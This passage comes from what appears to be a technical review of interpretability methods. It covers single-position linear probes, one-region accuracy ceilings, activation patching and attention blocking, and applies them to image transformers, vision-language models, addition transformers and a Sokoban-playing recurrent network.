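"Same or different" is again the most convenient label, because any reliable accuracy above 50% means both regions contributed. With photographs, researchers can't calculate the ceiling, but they can estimate it by blanking out one region and training a strong classifier on the rest of the image, which also accounts for cues in the background.

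A map with hundreds of positions will also contain some high values by chance. With 200 test images and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, and the best of 400 independent positions would score about 60%. Researchers who want to report the best position should choose it using one set of images and measure its accuracy on another.

### Which positions to probe

In a convolutional network, receptive fields narrow the search. The earliest positions that cover both lamps are in columns 4 and 5 at layer 3. Positions that cover only one lamp serve as a check. If a probe on one of them beats the ceiling, the images contain some other cue to the label. On networks with a grid of positions, researchers call single-position probes 1×1 probes, and they have used them on a network that plays Sokoban.

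The network may combine the regions many layers after its architecture first allows it to. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly each input pixel affects an activation. In ResNets, the area of pixels with an effect (the effective receptive field) was highly local and grew gradually. In image transformers it became global about midway through the network, although some attention heads already reached across the whole image in the lowest layers. So for a transformer, the researcher has to map all positions.

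Language models are easier because a causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If a label depends on two phrases, no position before the second phrase can hold information about both, so the earlier positions serve as a check here too. Probes often read the last token because it can draw on the whole text. But if the network combined the phrases at an earlier token and copied the result forward, probing only the last token may make the combination appear to happen later than it did.

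Most models that answer questions about images place the image patches before the question, so the mask prevents the patches' activations in the language model from depending on the question, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. Anything that relates the question to the image has to appear at the text tokens. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) therefore probes the final token as well as the image. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) compared token types on questions about documents and found the last token the most suitable for linear probes, though its image probe read an average over patches, which may have diluted local details. The mask is much less help in telling whether the network or the probe combined information from two regions of the image, because the patches have usually exchanged information in a separate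 vision encoder before the language model receives them.

The activation at a patch's position may also no longer describe that patch. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict where in the grid each image token came from. The classifiers succeeded in the early layers of the vision encoders but barely did in the last ones. Accuracy rose again inside the language model and peaked around layer 12 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. A map of a late encoder layer shows where the network stores something, which may not be where that thing is in the image.

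In many image transformers, the summary token is called the class token or CLS, and its final activation feeds the classifier. Some newer ones also add registers, a few extra tokens that likewise have no patch of their own. All of these tokens get their information about an image from the patches, so they are an obvious place to look for integration. In one version of CLIP, however, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that a linear probe classified images less accurately from CLS than from ordinary patches in the middle layers, and more accurately only in the last layers. Other models, such as SigLIP 2, have no class token and use an attention-pooling head instead, as *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) notes.

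### Arrival and computation

When a single-position probe beats the ceiling, the network has brought information about both regions to that position, but it may not have computed the label from that information. Suppose that in layer 4 attention copies the left lamp's bit to the right lamp's position, and that the network compares the two bits there in layer 6. The table gives the best possible probe accuracies at that position when each lamp is independently on half the time.

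| Layer | Is the left lamp on? Any probe | Are both on? Linear probe | Do they match? Probe with hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Decoding the left lamp at the right lamp's position tests whether its content has arrived. In this example, it arrives in layer 4.

Probe accuracy on "both on" rises to 100% in the same layer, although the network never computes it. If the activation holds $a$ and $b$ along perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, a linear probe with weights $u + v$ obtains $a + b$, the same sum that the pooled probe formed across positions. A probe that reads one position can still add two bits that are both present there, though it can't gather them from different positions. High accuracy on an additive label therefore doesn't show whether the network computed that label.

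The question "Do they match?" can show whether the network has compared the bits, provided that the probe is linear. The argument about groups of four pairs applies equally to two parts of one activation, so a linear probe cannot exceed 75% when the network has only copied the bits. The linear probe's accuracy rises to 100% in layer 6, where the network compares them. The probe with a hidden layer compares the bits itself as soon as both are present, so it places the network's comparison two layers too early.

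In a real network, the MLP that follows the attention step can make an XOR decodable by accident, as experiments on LLaMA-2 suggest, so control labels and properties with many values are still worth using. Researchers can also record the activation before and after the MLP in each layer. If a probe can read the left bit at both points but can tell whether the two bits match only after the MLP, the MLP probably made the comparison.

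Testing whether one object's colour has reached the other object's position requires separate data. In a balanced "same or different" set with 16 colours, the colours match in half the pairs. A probe at one object can therefore predict the other object's colour half the time by repeating the colour of the object at its own position, although chance is 6.25%. Drawing the two colours independently for this test avoids the problem.

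Sometimes a probe can read the joint property at a position where it can't read either region's content. The network then probably computed the property elsewhere and sent only the result to that position, so the researcher should look for the comparison at other positions in the same or earlier layers. The network can also spread a result over several positions, so that no probe on a single position beats the ceiling.

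### Probing at the equals sign

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, encountered this problem with transformers that add two numbers. They trained small four-layer models on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578. Some models output the result as a single token and others output it digit by digit, starting with the units. The "=" sign is a sensible place to probe because it comes after both numbers and the model has to begin its answer there. For each layer and each digit of the result, they trained a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units.

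In the last layer, the linear probes could read all three digits in models that output the whole result at once. In models that output one digit at a time, they could read only the units digit, which the model outputs next. The probe with the hidden layer gave similar results, except in models that received whole numbers and output digits. There, it predicted the tens and hundreds digits better than chance at layers 1 and 2 (of layers 0 to 3), but not at layer 3. The linear probe did not do so at any layer. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the probe with the hidden layer was "partially solving the task itself".

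That explanation is plausible. The two numbers could have reached the "=" sign in a form that lets a hidden layer do some of the addition. Decoding the original numbers' digits at the "=" sign would have tested this, but the team's probes predicted only digits of the result.

The hundreds digit also shows why chance is the wrong comparison. The team drew each result uniformly from 0 to 999, then the first number uniformly from 0 up to the result. Someone who knows only the first number can name the result's hundreds digit about 29% of the time by guessing the same hundreds digit or the next one up. In the models that received whole numbers and output digits, the linear probe reached 18% on this digit in the last layer, which is above the 10% expected by chance but is no evidence that the "=" sign held information about both numbers.

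The team then trained models to write the hundreds digit first. To get that digit right, a model must know whether the lower digits produce a carry. In the models that received whole numbers, linear probes now predicted the units digit with 56% accuracy before the model had to output it. Knowing only one of the numbers barely helps predict this digit, so both must have contributed. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models partly work out later digits because the first one depends on them.

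A simpler possibility is that the models had only copied the units digits of both numbers to the "=" sign, where they help determine the carry, and that the linear probe added them. If the two digits $a$ and $b$ are evenly distributed, the probe can compute $a + b$ and answer with the correct last digit for every sum from 4 to 13. These sums cover 75% of all pairs, and each of the ten possible last digits occurs exactly once among them. Since a linear probe could reach 75% from copied digits, 56% does not show that the models had added them.

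### Single patches in image transformers

Several studies from 2021 to 2023 read individual positions in image transformers and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Raghu and colleagues compared two versions of one transformer, one trained to classify images from its class token and the other from the average over all patches. At each layer, they fitted linear probes for the ImageNet classes, using ten images per class.

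In the version trained with averaging, probes on single patches did poorly in the early layers but almost matched the probe on the average by the last layer. They did poorly even in the last layers of the version trained with a class token, though a probe on the average over positions performed about as well there as one on the class token until the last several layers. The averaged probe alone would not have shown that individual patches in this version revealed little about the class. The two versions had essentially the same architecture, so how a network has learned to produce its output can determine where a single-position probe finds information.

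Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, reported a different result for a network with a class token. They took the network's own classifier, which normally reads that token, and applied it to single patches after the last layer. Its accuracy was 75.75% on average across the patches and 80.16% at the best patch, compared with 84.20% in normal use. They concluded that the last layer mixes all the patches together, explicitly disagreeing with Raghu and colleagues, who had described patches as staying local. The two groups used different models, and a classifier trained with the whole network is much better at identifying the class than a probe fitted to ten images per class. Either difference could explain some of the disagreement.

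In a second experiment, Ghiasi and colleagues inserted the class token only before the last of 12 layers, with the same value for every image. The network still classified 78.61% of images correctly, so it doesn't need to build up a global summary in the class token layer by layer. But this doesn't show much about whether the network had combined information across patches before the last layer. A single attention step takes a weighted average over patches, as an attention probe does, so the last layer could have gathered separate pieces of evidence itself.

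Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found clearer evidence that information moves between patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of patches have activations with roughly ten times the usual length. They emerge around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform areas of background. The team trained classifiers on one randomly chosen patch per image, either a high-norm patch or an ordinary one:

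| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |

A patch of empty sky doesn't show the model of an aircraft, so the network must have moved that information into the activation at that position. The network had also discarded much of the activation's information about the patch's location in the image.

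A standard accuracy map could easily miss these patches because they occur in different places in different images. If they were spread evenly, any grid cell would hold one in only about 2% of images, which would barely change the accuracy of a probe tied to that cell. Darcet and colleagues found the information because they selected patches by the norm of their activations. When they then trained models with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. Registers occupy the same positions for every image, so they are much easier to probe.

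Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the ImageNet test on more models:

| Model | Class token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, small | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Swin, small | 82.0% (mean of patches) | 74.1% | 76.2% |
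| PVT, b2 | 80.9% (mean of patches) | 69.3% | 63.5% |

High-norm patches also appear in smaller models, contrary to what the original study suggested, but they don't always hold more information about the class. In PVT, which shrinks its grid from stage to stage, they hold less than ordinary patches. A rule for choosing positions in one architecture may fail in another. Registers added little to a classifier that already read the class token and the average patch. In the small DINOv2 model, for example, accuracy fell from 82.28% to 82.12%. The registers probably hold much the same class information as the class token.

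Researchers sometimes use the class token's attention in the last layer to judge which patches the network uses. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this on DINOv2 models with registers by letting the class token attend only to patches, or only to registers, in that layer. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the normal output. In the two larger models they did not, and in the largest, the registers reproduced the output better than the patches did. The largest model without registers relied mainly on the class token's own activation from the previous layer. In these large models, most of the combining had apparently happened before the last layer, so that layer's attention map would be a poor guide to which patches the network used. The smaller models fit better with Ghiasi and colleagues' account,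 based on a transformer of similar size, that the last layer gathers evidence from patches.

### Counts and relations in vision-language models

More recent work applies per-position probes to models that combine a vision encoder with a language model. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on simple diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows. In each layer, they used the same linear probe for every patch.

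In a pilot, the probe for the colour of node A reached near-perfect accuracy at certain patches by outputting whatever colour was there, whether or not it belonged to node A. The team therefore added an equal number of training diagrams without node A, labelled "absent", so that the probe had to detect the node as well as the colour.

In the vision encoder, node A's colour and shape were readable near the node itself. Counts were readable at almost every patch in the later layers, including patches of empty background. For relations between two nodes, such as whether an arrow joins A and B, probe accuracy was close to chance at every patch. Yoshida and colleagues note that the network may still encode these relations nonlinearly or across several positions.

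The results on counts should be judged against a higher threshold than the one the team used. One task was to count how many of the five nodes carry the letter A, with the answers 1 to 5 equally common, and the team treated any accuracy above 20% as a success. If the letters are assigned at random, someone who sees only one node can guess "five" if it carries an A and "one" if it doesn't, and will be right $\tfrac15 + \tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac45 = 36\%$ of the time. An accuracy of 30% at an empty patch would show that information had arrived from elsewhere in the diagram, but only an accuracy above 36% would require information about more than one node.

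In the language model, the team trained a separate probe for each word of the question. For most properties, accuracy jumped at the words that name the relevant node or arrow. This suggests that the model gathers the details it needs from the image at those words. Counts were readable from the first word, before the question had specified anything.

Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, trained a probe with two hidden layers at every position and layer of Molmo, another vision-language model. Their images contained between 1 and 200 simple shapes. The probes predicted the number of shapes well at virtually every position, and at text tokens they did so after the first layer. Text tokens contain no part of the image, so the count or something closely related to it must have reached them from other positions.

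The result is weaker evidence for the image patches because the regions are not independent. If the shapes are scattered evenly, a tenth of the image will contain about one shape when there are 10 in total and about 20 when there are 200. A position with information about only its own surroundings could therefore estimate the total from how crowded they are, and $k/N$ would greatly understate the one-region ceiling.

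Hannan and colleagues also removed image tokens at random before they entered the language model. Removing half of them cut the model's counting performance by about half, which would be surprising if every token held the exact count. They attribute the drop to the model attending only to certain tokens when it counts. It is also possible that most positions hold a rough estimate, which is enough for a probe to do well, while an exact answer requires information about individual shapes from many patches.

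## Comparing local, averaged and whole-board probes in a Sokoban-playing network

Two research groups have studied networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, using probes that read anything from one square of the board to all of them. Whole-board probes predicted the network's estimate of its future reward far better than single-square probes did, probably because the whole-board probes themselves combined information from different squares. Single-square probes predicted the network's planned moves nearly as well as larger probes did.

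### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network design, called DRC. A DRC network learns from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. Its core is three stacked convolutional layers that run three times before each move. Each layer keeps a memory from one run to the next. The layers preserve the layout of the board, so every square has its own activation in every layer.

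Each layer combines a square with its immediate neighbours, and nine layer steps per move are enough to carry information across the playable area. Guez and colleagues also added a faster route. After each run, the network takes the mean and maximum of each activation channel over the whole board, transforms them linearly and feeds the result back to every square. This improved performance only slightly, but it means that a square's activations can contain information about almost anything on the board.

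After the last run, an output head reads all the squares at once. It passes them through a hidden layer of 256 units and produces probabilities for the next move and an estimate of future reward, called the value.

### Probing for the value

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, wanted to know whether such a network searches, meaning it generates several plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value, so they trained linear probes to predict the output head's value. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

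| Probe | Numbers it reads | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Whole board | 6,400 | 97.7–99.7% |
| Mean over the board | 64 | 95.2–99.5% |
| Single square | 64 | 41.0–79.2% |

The mean-pooled probe has no more weights than the single-square probe, so its advantage must come from adding up evidence across squares. Taufeeque and colleagues think the mean-pooled and whole-board probes are probably counting the squares the agent will step on, a number that almost fully determines the value.

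A small example shows how this works. Take an open board of 4 by 4 squares with one box in row 2, column 2, and a target in row 4 of the same column. The agent starts in the top left corner, steps right and then pushes the box down twice. Suppose that each square's activation includes a number $m_p$, which is 1 if the agent will step on that square and 0 otherwise:

$$\begin{matrix}0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{matrix}$$

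In the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, each step costs 0.1, a box on a target earns 1 and finishing the level earns 10. The value of this plan, if later rewards count fully, is

$$11 - 0.1\sum_p m_p = 11 - 1.6\,\bar m = 10.7,$$

where $\bar m$ is the mean over the 16 squares. If the agent starts in the bottom left corner instead, it has to walk around the box and steps on six squares, so the value is 10.4. A whole-board probe gets both answers right with a weight of −0.1 on every $m_p$, and a mean-pooled probe does so with a weight of −1.6 on the mean. Yet each square contains information only about whether the agent will step there.

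The real network discounts each later step by a factor of 0.97. With one box left and $n$ steps to go, the value is then

$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.97 + \dots + 0.97^{\,n-1}) + 11 \cdot 0.97^{\,n-1}.$$

This still depends only on $n$, and the curve is nearly straight. If $n$ is spread evenly between 1 and 30, a linear function of the count explains almost 99% of the variance.

Counting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The count misses repeat visits to a square. The team also recorded the activations on hard levels, most of which the network fails to solve, so much of the variation in value may depend on the network's estimate of whether it will solve the level. But a pooled probe could add up local evidence for this estimate too, such as which boxes have a planned route to a target.

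### How the network itself combines the board

The output head also reads the whole board, so the network may not compute the value until the head. A linear probe on the whole last layer approximates what the head does, so its success doesn't show that the network combined the squares before that point. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, suggests that the head itself probably counts the squares on the planned paths.

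The single-square results are also harder to interpret than they look, because the network feeds a summary of the board back to every square. This summary is a transformed version of an average similar to the one a mean-pooled probe reads. A single-square probe could therefore explain much of the variance even if that square has nothing to do with the plan.

This seems to happen to some extent. Walls fill the border of the team's boards, which is 36 of the 100 squares. If the activations at the border contained no information about the value, a probe scored over all 100 squares could explain at most 64% of the variance. In the best layer, the probe explained 79.2%, so some information about the value must have reached the border, although part of it may have come only from neighbouring squares.

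The next move is a clearer example. In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that encode the next move at the agent's own square. (A channel is one entry of the activation vector, taken at every square.) The network takes the maximum of these channels over the board and spreads it to every square through other channels. Because the network itself has distributed this global information, a linear probe on a single square in the last layer can detect that the next move is "left" with an F1 score of 85.0% and "right" with 92.2%, wherever the agent is. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall, the share of that class that it finds.)

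The network evidently doesn't do the same for the value, since single-square probes don't match the mean-pooled one. It has little need to, because the output head can sum over the squares itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues also checked whether the single-square probe gave different values for competing plans. They found no such pattern and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing plan values. This is weak evidence, because they trained the probe to predict the same number at every square of a board, which wouldn't teach it to distinguish one plan from another. Their later study describes the activations along a planned path as similar to a value, because competing paths suppress each other and the stronger one usually wins.

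### Planned directions at single squares

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC network and probed it for two properties of each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both properties can also take the value "never". The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the level.

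Their 1×1 probe reads the 32 memory values at a single square and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers. The 3×3 probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. As a baseline, the team trained both kinds of probe on the raw board, where seven numbers per square indicate whether it holds a wall, a box, a target and so on. The table gives F1 scores for box pushes, in percent.

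| Next push | 1×1, layer 2 | 3×3, layer 2 | 1×1, raw board | 3×3, raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 91.3 | 93.1 | 0 | 39.8 |
| Down | 92.6 | 93.5 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Left | 92.5 | 93.5 | 0 | 40.7 |
| Right | 91.6 | 93.8 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| Never | 99.4 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 96.6 |

The high scores for "never" mean little, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. The 1×1 probe on the raw board apparently predicts "right" for every box that is not yet on a target and "never" for almost everything else. It can't do much better, since one raw square shows that a box is there but not where the box should go.

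Adding the neighbouring squares to the probe's input raised its average score over the four directions from 8% to 41% on the raw board, so the neighbours contain evidence that a linear probe can use. On layer 2, the same change raised the average only from 92.0% to 93.5%. The larger probe should have gained much more if the network had left this evidence at separate squares for a probe to combine. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the planned direction at the square it concerns.

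The comparison is less clear in the other layers. In layers 1 and 3, adding the neighbours raised the average from about 84% to about 92%, closing half the gap to a perfect score. On the raw board, adding them closed only about a third of the corresponding gap. So whether the gain on the activations looks small depends partly on how one measures it.

The network may also store some of the information slightly out of place. In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels are shifted by one square, and occasionally by two, from the part of the board they describe. A 3×3 probe would find some of these channels that a 1×1 probe would miss. The study used a separately trained network with the same design, so similar shifts could explain some of the gain that Bush and colleagues saw. In that case, each piece of information would still be stored at a single square, but not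 the expected one.

The 1×1 scores themselves are stronger evidence that the network combined information. A raw square has only seven states, and a linear probe can learn a separate answer for each, so the 1×1 baseline is close to the one-region ceiling. In the network's layers, the 1×1 probes scored between 80% and 93% for every push direction, so the activation at a square must depend on other parts of the board.

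For the agent's own steps, the averages on single squares were lower, between 76% and 82%, and adding the neighbouring squares raised them by 4 to 10 points. On the raw board, adding them raised the average from 6% to 35%.

Bush and colleagues also tried 5×5 and 7×7 probes, which can detect information that the network has spread over too wide an area for a 3×3 probe. A 7×7 window centred near the middle covers most of the board. Widening the window improved the probes on the activations much less than it improved the baseline, so the network is unlikely to store much of the planned direction in pieces several squares apart.

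A linear probe could still be adding up separate clues within one activation, such as "there is a target to the right" and "the way is clear". The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues makes this less likely, because it found individual channels that are strongly active at a square when the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. Researchers can therefore read much of the plan without training a probe.

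### Actions several steps ahead

A network could also plan by storing a list of future actions, such as "left, left, up, right". To test this, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations across the whole board to predict which action the agent would take $n$ steps later, for each $n$ from 1 to 10. Each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe. These probes did only slightly better than linear probes trained on the raw board.

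Since a linear whole-board probe can compute anything a linear single-square probe can, this failure is evidence that no square's memory holds "the action in five steps" in a linearly readable form. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the probes were trained on about 107,000 positions, only about ten per weight, and successive positions in a level are very similar. But Bush and colleagues' conclusion that the network doesn't represent its plan as a numbered list of actions seems reasonable.

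The 1×1 probes show that the activations contain the plan, but a whole-board probe can't read the actions from it because a fixed weighted sum can't follow a path through boards with different layouts. In the small example above, the planned directions on the three marked squares are right, down and down. A probe can find the value just by counting the marked squares. To find the third action, it would have to start at the agent and follow the directions from square to square, because the earlier directions determine which square holds that action.

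Bush and colleagues suggest that their probes beat the baseline because the planned directions carry some information about future actions. Their conclusion is best supported for actions after the next one, because probes on single squares can predict the next move in Taufeeque and colleagues' network. However, those probes could also read the layer's outputs, whereas Bush and colleagues' probes read only the layer's memory.

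### Joining layers instead of squares

A probe can combine information across layers in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, to play Sokoban. They probed it for the direction of future box pushes at each square. A linear probe on all layers' activations, joined into one vector of 1,024 numbers, reached an F1 score of 84.5%, compared with 63.9% for the best single-layer probe.

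The joined probe concatenates activations from different layers instead of different positions. If one layer represents that a box will pass through a square and another represents that the route runs horizontally, the probe can add the two, even if no single layer represents both in a linearly readable form.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The gap between the joined probe and the single-layer probes is consistent with this, but the joined probe also has several times as many weights. Either way, the joined probe's 84.5% measures how much of the plan a linear probe can recover from all the layers together, and any single layer may contain less in linear form. Taufeeque and colleagues also joined the three layers of the DRC network for their direction probes. Bush and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and found similar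 scores in all three, so in their network a single layer is enough.

### Changing the plan at single squares

Both groups tested whether the network uses the vectors that the local probes found. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the agent and 200 for a box. Without interference, the network takes the short route. They added the 1×1 probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory at squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

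| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the network from it. Their success on the agent's route varied between the five random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points. The trained probes did much better in every layer, which suggests that the network uses the directions they learned. For box pushes, the 1×1 probe predicted best in layer 2, but changing the activations worked best in layer 3, so the layer where a probe is most accurate is not always the one where an intervention has the most effect.

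Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. They changed the activation at a single square so that the probe's output switched to a different direction, then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. For box pushes, this worked in 49.3% of cases on average, and in 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions took effect without an obvious dead end. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, although the probe for those steps predicted them with an F1 score of 72.3%.

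In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels they had identified instead of using the probes' directions. The success rate rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for box pushes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's steps. They attribute the probes' lower scores to weights on channels that are only correlated with the plan. The agent's steps remained harder to change because their channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves in which it was pushing one.

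## Checking a location by changing activations

A probe can decode information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change an activation and see whether the output changes, as in the Sokoban experiments and in Lepori and colleagues' test on "same" and "different". Those experiments changed activations along directions that a probe had found. Activation patching needs no probe, because the researcher copies a whole activation from one run of the network into another.

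### Copying one activation into another run

Take two images of the lamps that differ in only one region. In image 1 both lamps are off, so they match. In image 2 the left lamp is on. The researcher then takes three steps:

1. Run the network on image 2 and record the activation at the right lamp's position after a chosen layer.
2. Run the network on image 1, replace the activation at that position with the recorded one, and let the later layers continue as usual.
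3. Check whether the answer changes from "same" to "different".

The right lamp is off in both images, so the two activations at its position are identical unless information about the left lamp has arrived there. If the patch changes the answer, the information has arrived and the network uses it. When the output is a number, researchers usually report the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

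$$\frac{\text{patched output} - \text{output for image 1}}{\text{output for image 2} - \text{output for image 1}}.$$

The transformer in the earlier example copies the left bit to the right lamp's position in layer 4 and compares the bits in layer 6. Suppose the network then copies the result to the summary token in layer 8 and bases its answer on that token. The table shows which patches would change the answer, and how well a linear probe at the right lamp's position could classify whether the lamps match.

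| After layer | Patch at left lamp | Patch at right lamp | Patch at summary token | Best linear probe at right lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | changes answer | no effect | no effect | 50% |
| 4–5 | no effect | changes answer | no effect | 75% |
| 6–7 | no effect | changes answer | no effect | 100% |
| 8 onwards | no effect | no effect | changes answer | 100% |

The patches show when the information moves and when the network stops using the right lamp's position, which the probe would not detect. But the researcher still needs the probe to distinguish layer 4, where the position holds two separate bits, from layer 6, where it holds the result of comparing them.

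With more varied inputs, patching can also show what a position holds. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, asked models for the colour of one of three squares in a row, identified by its place relative to another. They copied the last token's activation into this run from a run on a second image, with different colours and a different target square. If that activation held the target's place in the row, the model should name the colour at that place in the original image. If it held the target's colour, the model should name that colour from the second image. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the patch had no effect up to layer 19, transferred the place in layers 20 to 22, and transferred the colour from layer 23 onwards.

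### Blocking attention between regions

The companion test blocks attention between two regions, as in the separate-region baseline, but in only some layers, and measures how much worse the network's answers become.

In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) treated the frames of a video as regions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on videos and showed it eight frames at a time. When they stopped each frame's tokens from attending to earlier frames throughout the first half of the layers, the model failed on 18% to 61% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the task. For example, it described a sphere moving right as moving left.

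On three tasks with two possible answers, the loss was only 18% to 24%, compared with about half for guessing. The question's tokens could still attend to every frame, so the model may have combined some of the frames at those tokens instead.

Kim and colleagues also applied the block to nine consecutive layers at a time and found that it reduced performance most in the early and middle layers. Blocking fewer layers had less effect because information could get around the block. A small drop from blocking one layer is therefore weak evidence that no information crosses at that layer. The critical layers also differ between models. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* reports that blocking attention to an object's tokens mattered most in the early and middle layers of LLaVA, and in the middle and later layers of InternVL.

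Patching and blocking agreed closely in a much simpler case. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of different types. At a closing bracket, patching before the second layer's attention step recovered none of the correct answers, and patching after it recovered all of them. Blocking that layer's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. Together, the tests show that the network retrieves the opening bracket's type in that single attention step.

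### Decodable or not, influential or not

Probing and patching the same position can give four combinations of results. In this table, "decodable" means the probe beats the one-region ceiling.

| Decodable? | Does the patch change the answer? | Possible explanations | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The position holds the information and the network uses it | Check whether the network has compared the regions or only gathered their contents |
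| Yes | No | The network has already read the information, never reads it or has other copies | Patch earlier layers and several positions together |
| No | Yes | The position holds only part of the information, or holds it in a form the probe can't read | Probe for the other region's content, with more data |
| No | No | The information is absent or spread over many positions | Test larger groups of positions |

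The second row needs careful interpretation because one intervention without an effect doesn't prove that a network ignores a piece of information. Sharma and colleagues could also decode how deeply nested each bracket was, but removing the decoded directions barely changed accuracy, so they concluded that the network doesn't need this information. However, when they changed the vectors that attention compares, they found signs that nesting depth does help the network choose where to attend.

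### Image transformers that count objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between the two in both directions in a single network. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a 12-layer image transformer, to count from 1 to 10 black objects, each a square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three. The dataset had 100 images per count, a quarter of them for testing, and the network learned to count the objects correctly in every image.

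In the patching experiments, one object was removed from an image with two objects, and activations were copied between the two versions in both directions. Linear probes were also trained to predict the count from a single position.

| Position | Layers where patching changed the answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The removed object | Early | Low in early layers |
| The object in both images | Middle | Rises through the middle layers, above 90% only in the final ones |
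| Class token | Final | Above 90% from the middle layers onwards |

The second row is the most important for locating integration. The remaining object has the same appearance and position in both images, so its activation can differ only because information about the other object has reached it. In the middle layers, copying this activation from one image to the other changed the network's count from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. By then, the network had therefore moved information about one object to the other's position and was using it. Waiting for the probe to reach 90% at that position would have placed this transfer several layers too late.

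The probe may have done poorly because it had to predict the total count, while each object's position held only part of it. In another test, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activations from an image with four objects into an image with only the rectangle. In layers 6 to 8 (numbered from 0), this raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 4. A probe for whether there was another object might have succeeded. The probes also had only 750 training examples for activations of 768 numbers each.

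In the final layers, the probe could decode the count from the objects' image patches, but changing those patches' activations no longer changed the answer. Changing them after the last layer can't affect the answer, because the classifier uses only the class token. In the layers just before the last, attention could still have carried information from the patches to the class token, but evidently it no longer carried anything that affected the answer.

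The class token showed a different mismatch in the middle layers, where the count could be decoded from it but patching it had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention steps keep adding information from the objects' image patches, which would override the change made by patching. They call this explanation preliminary.

### When no single position is enough

The main objection to testing one position at a time is that a network can spread the combined information across so many positions that probing or patching any single one finds nothing.

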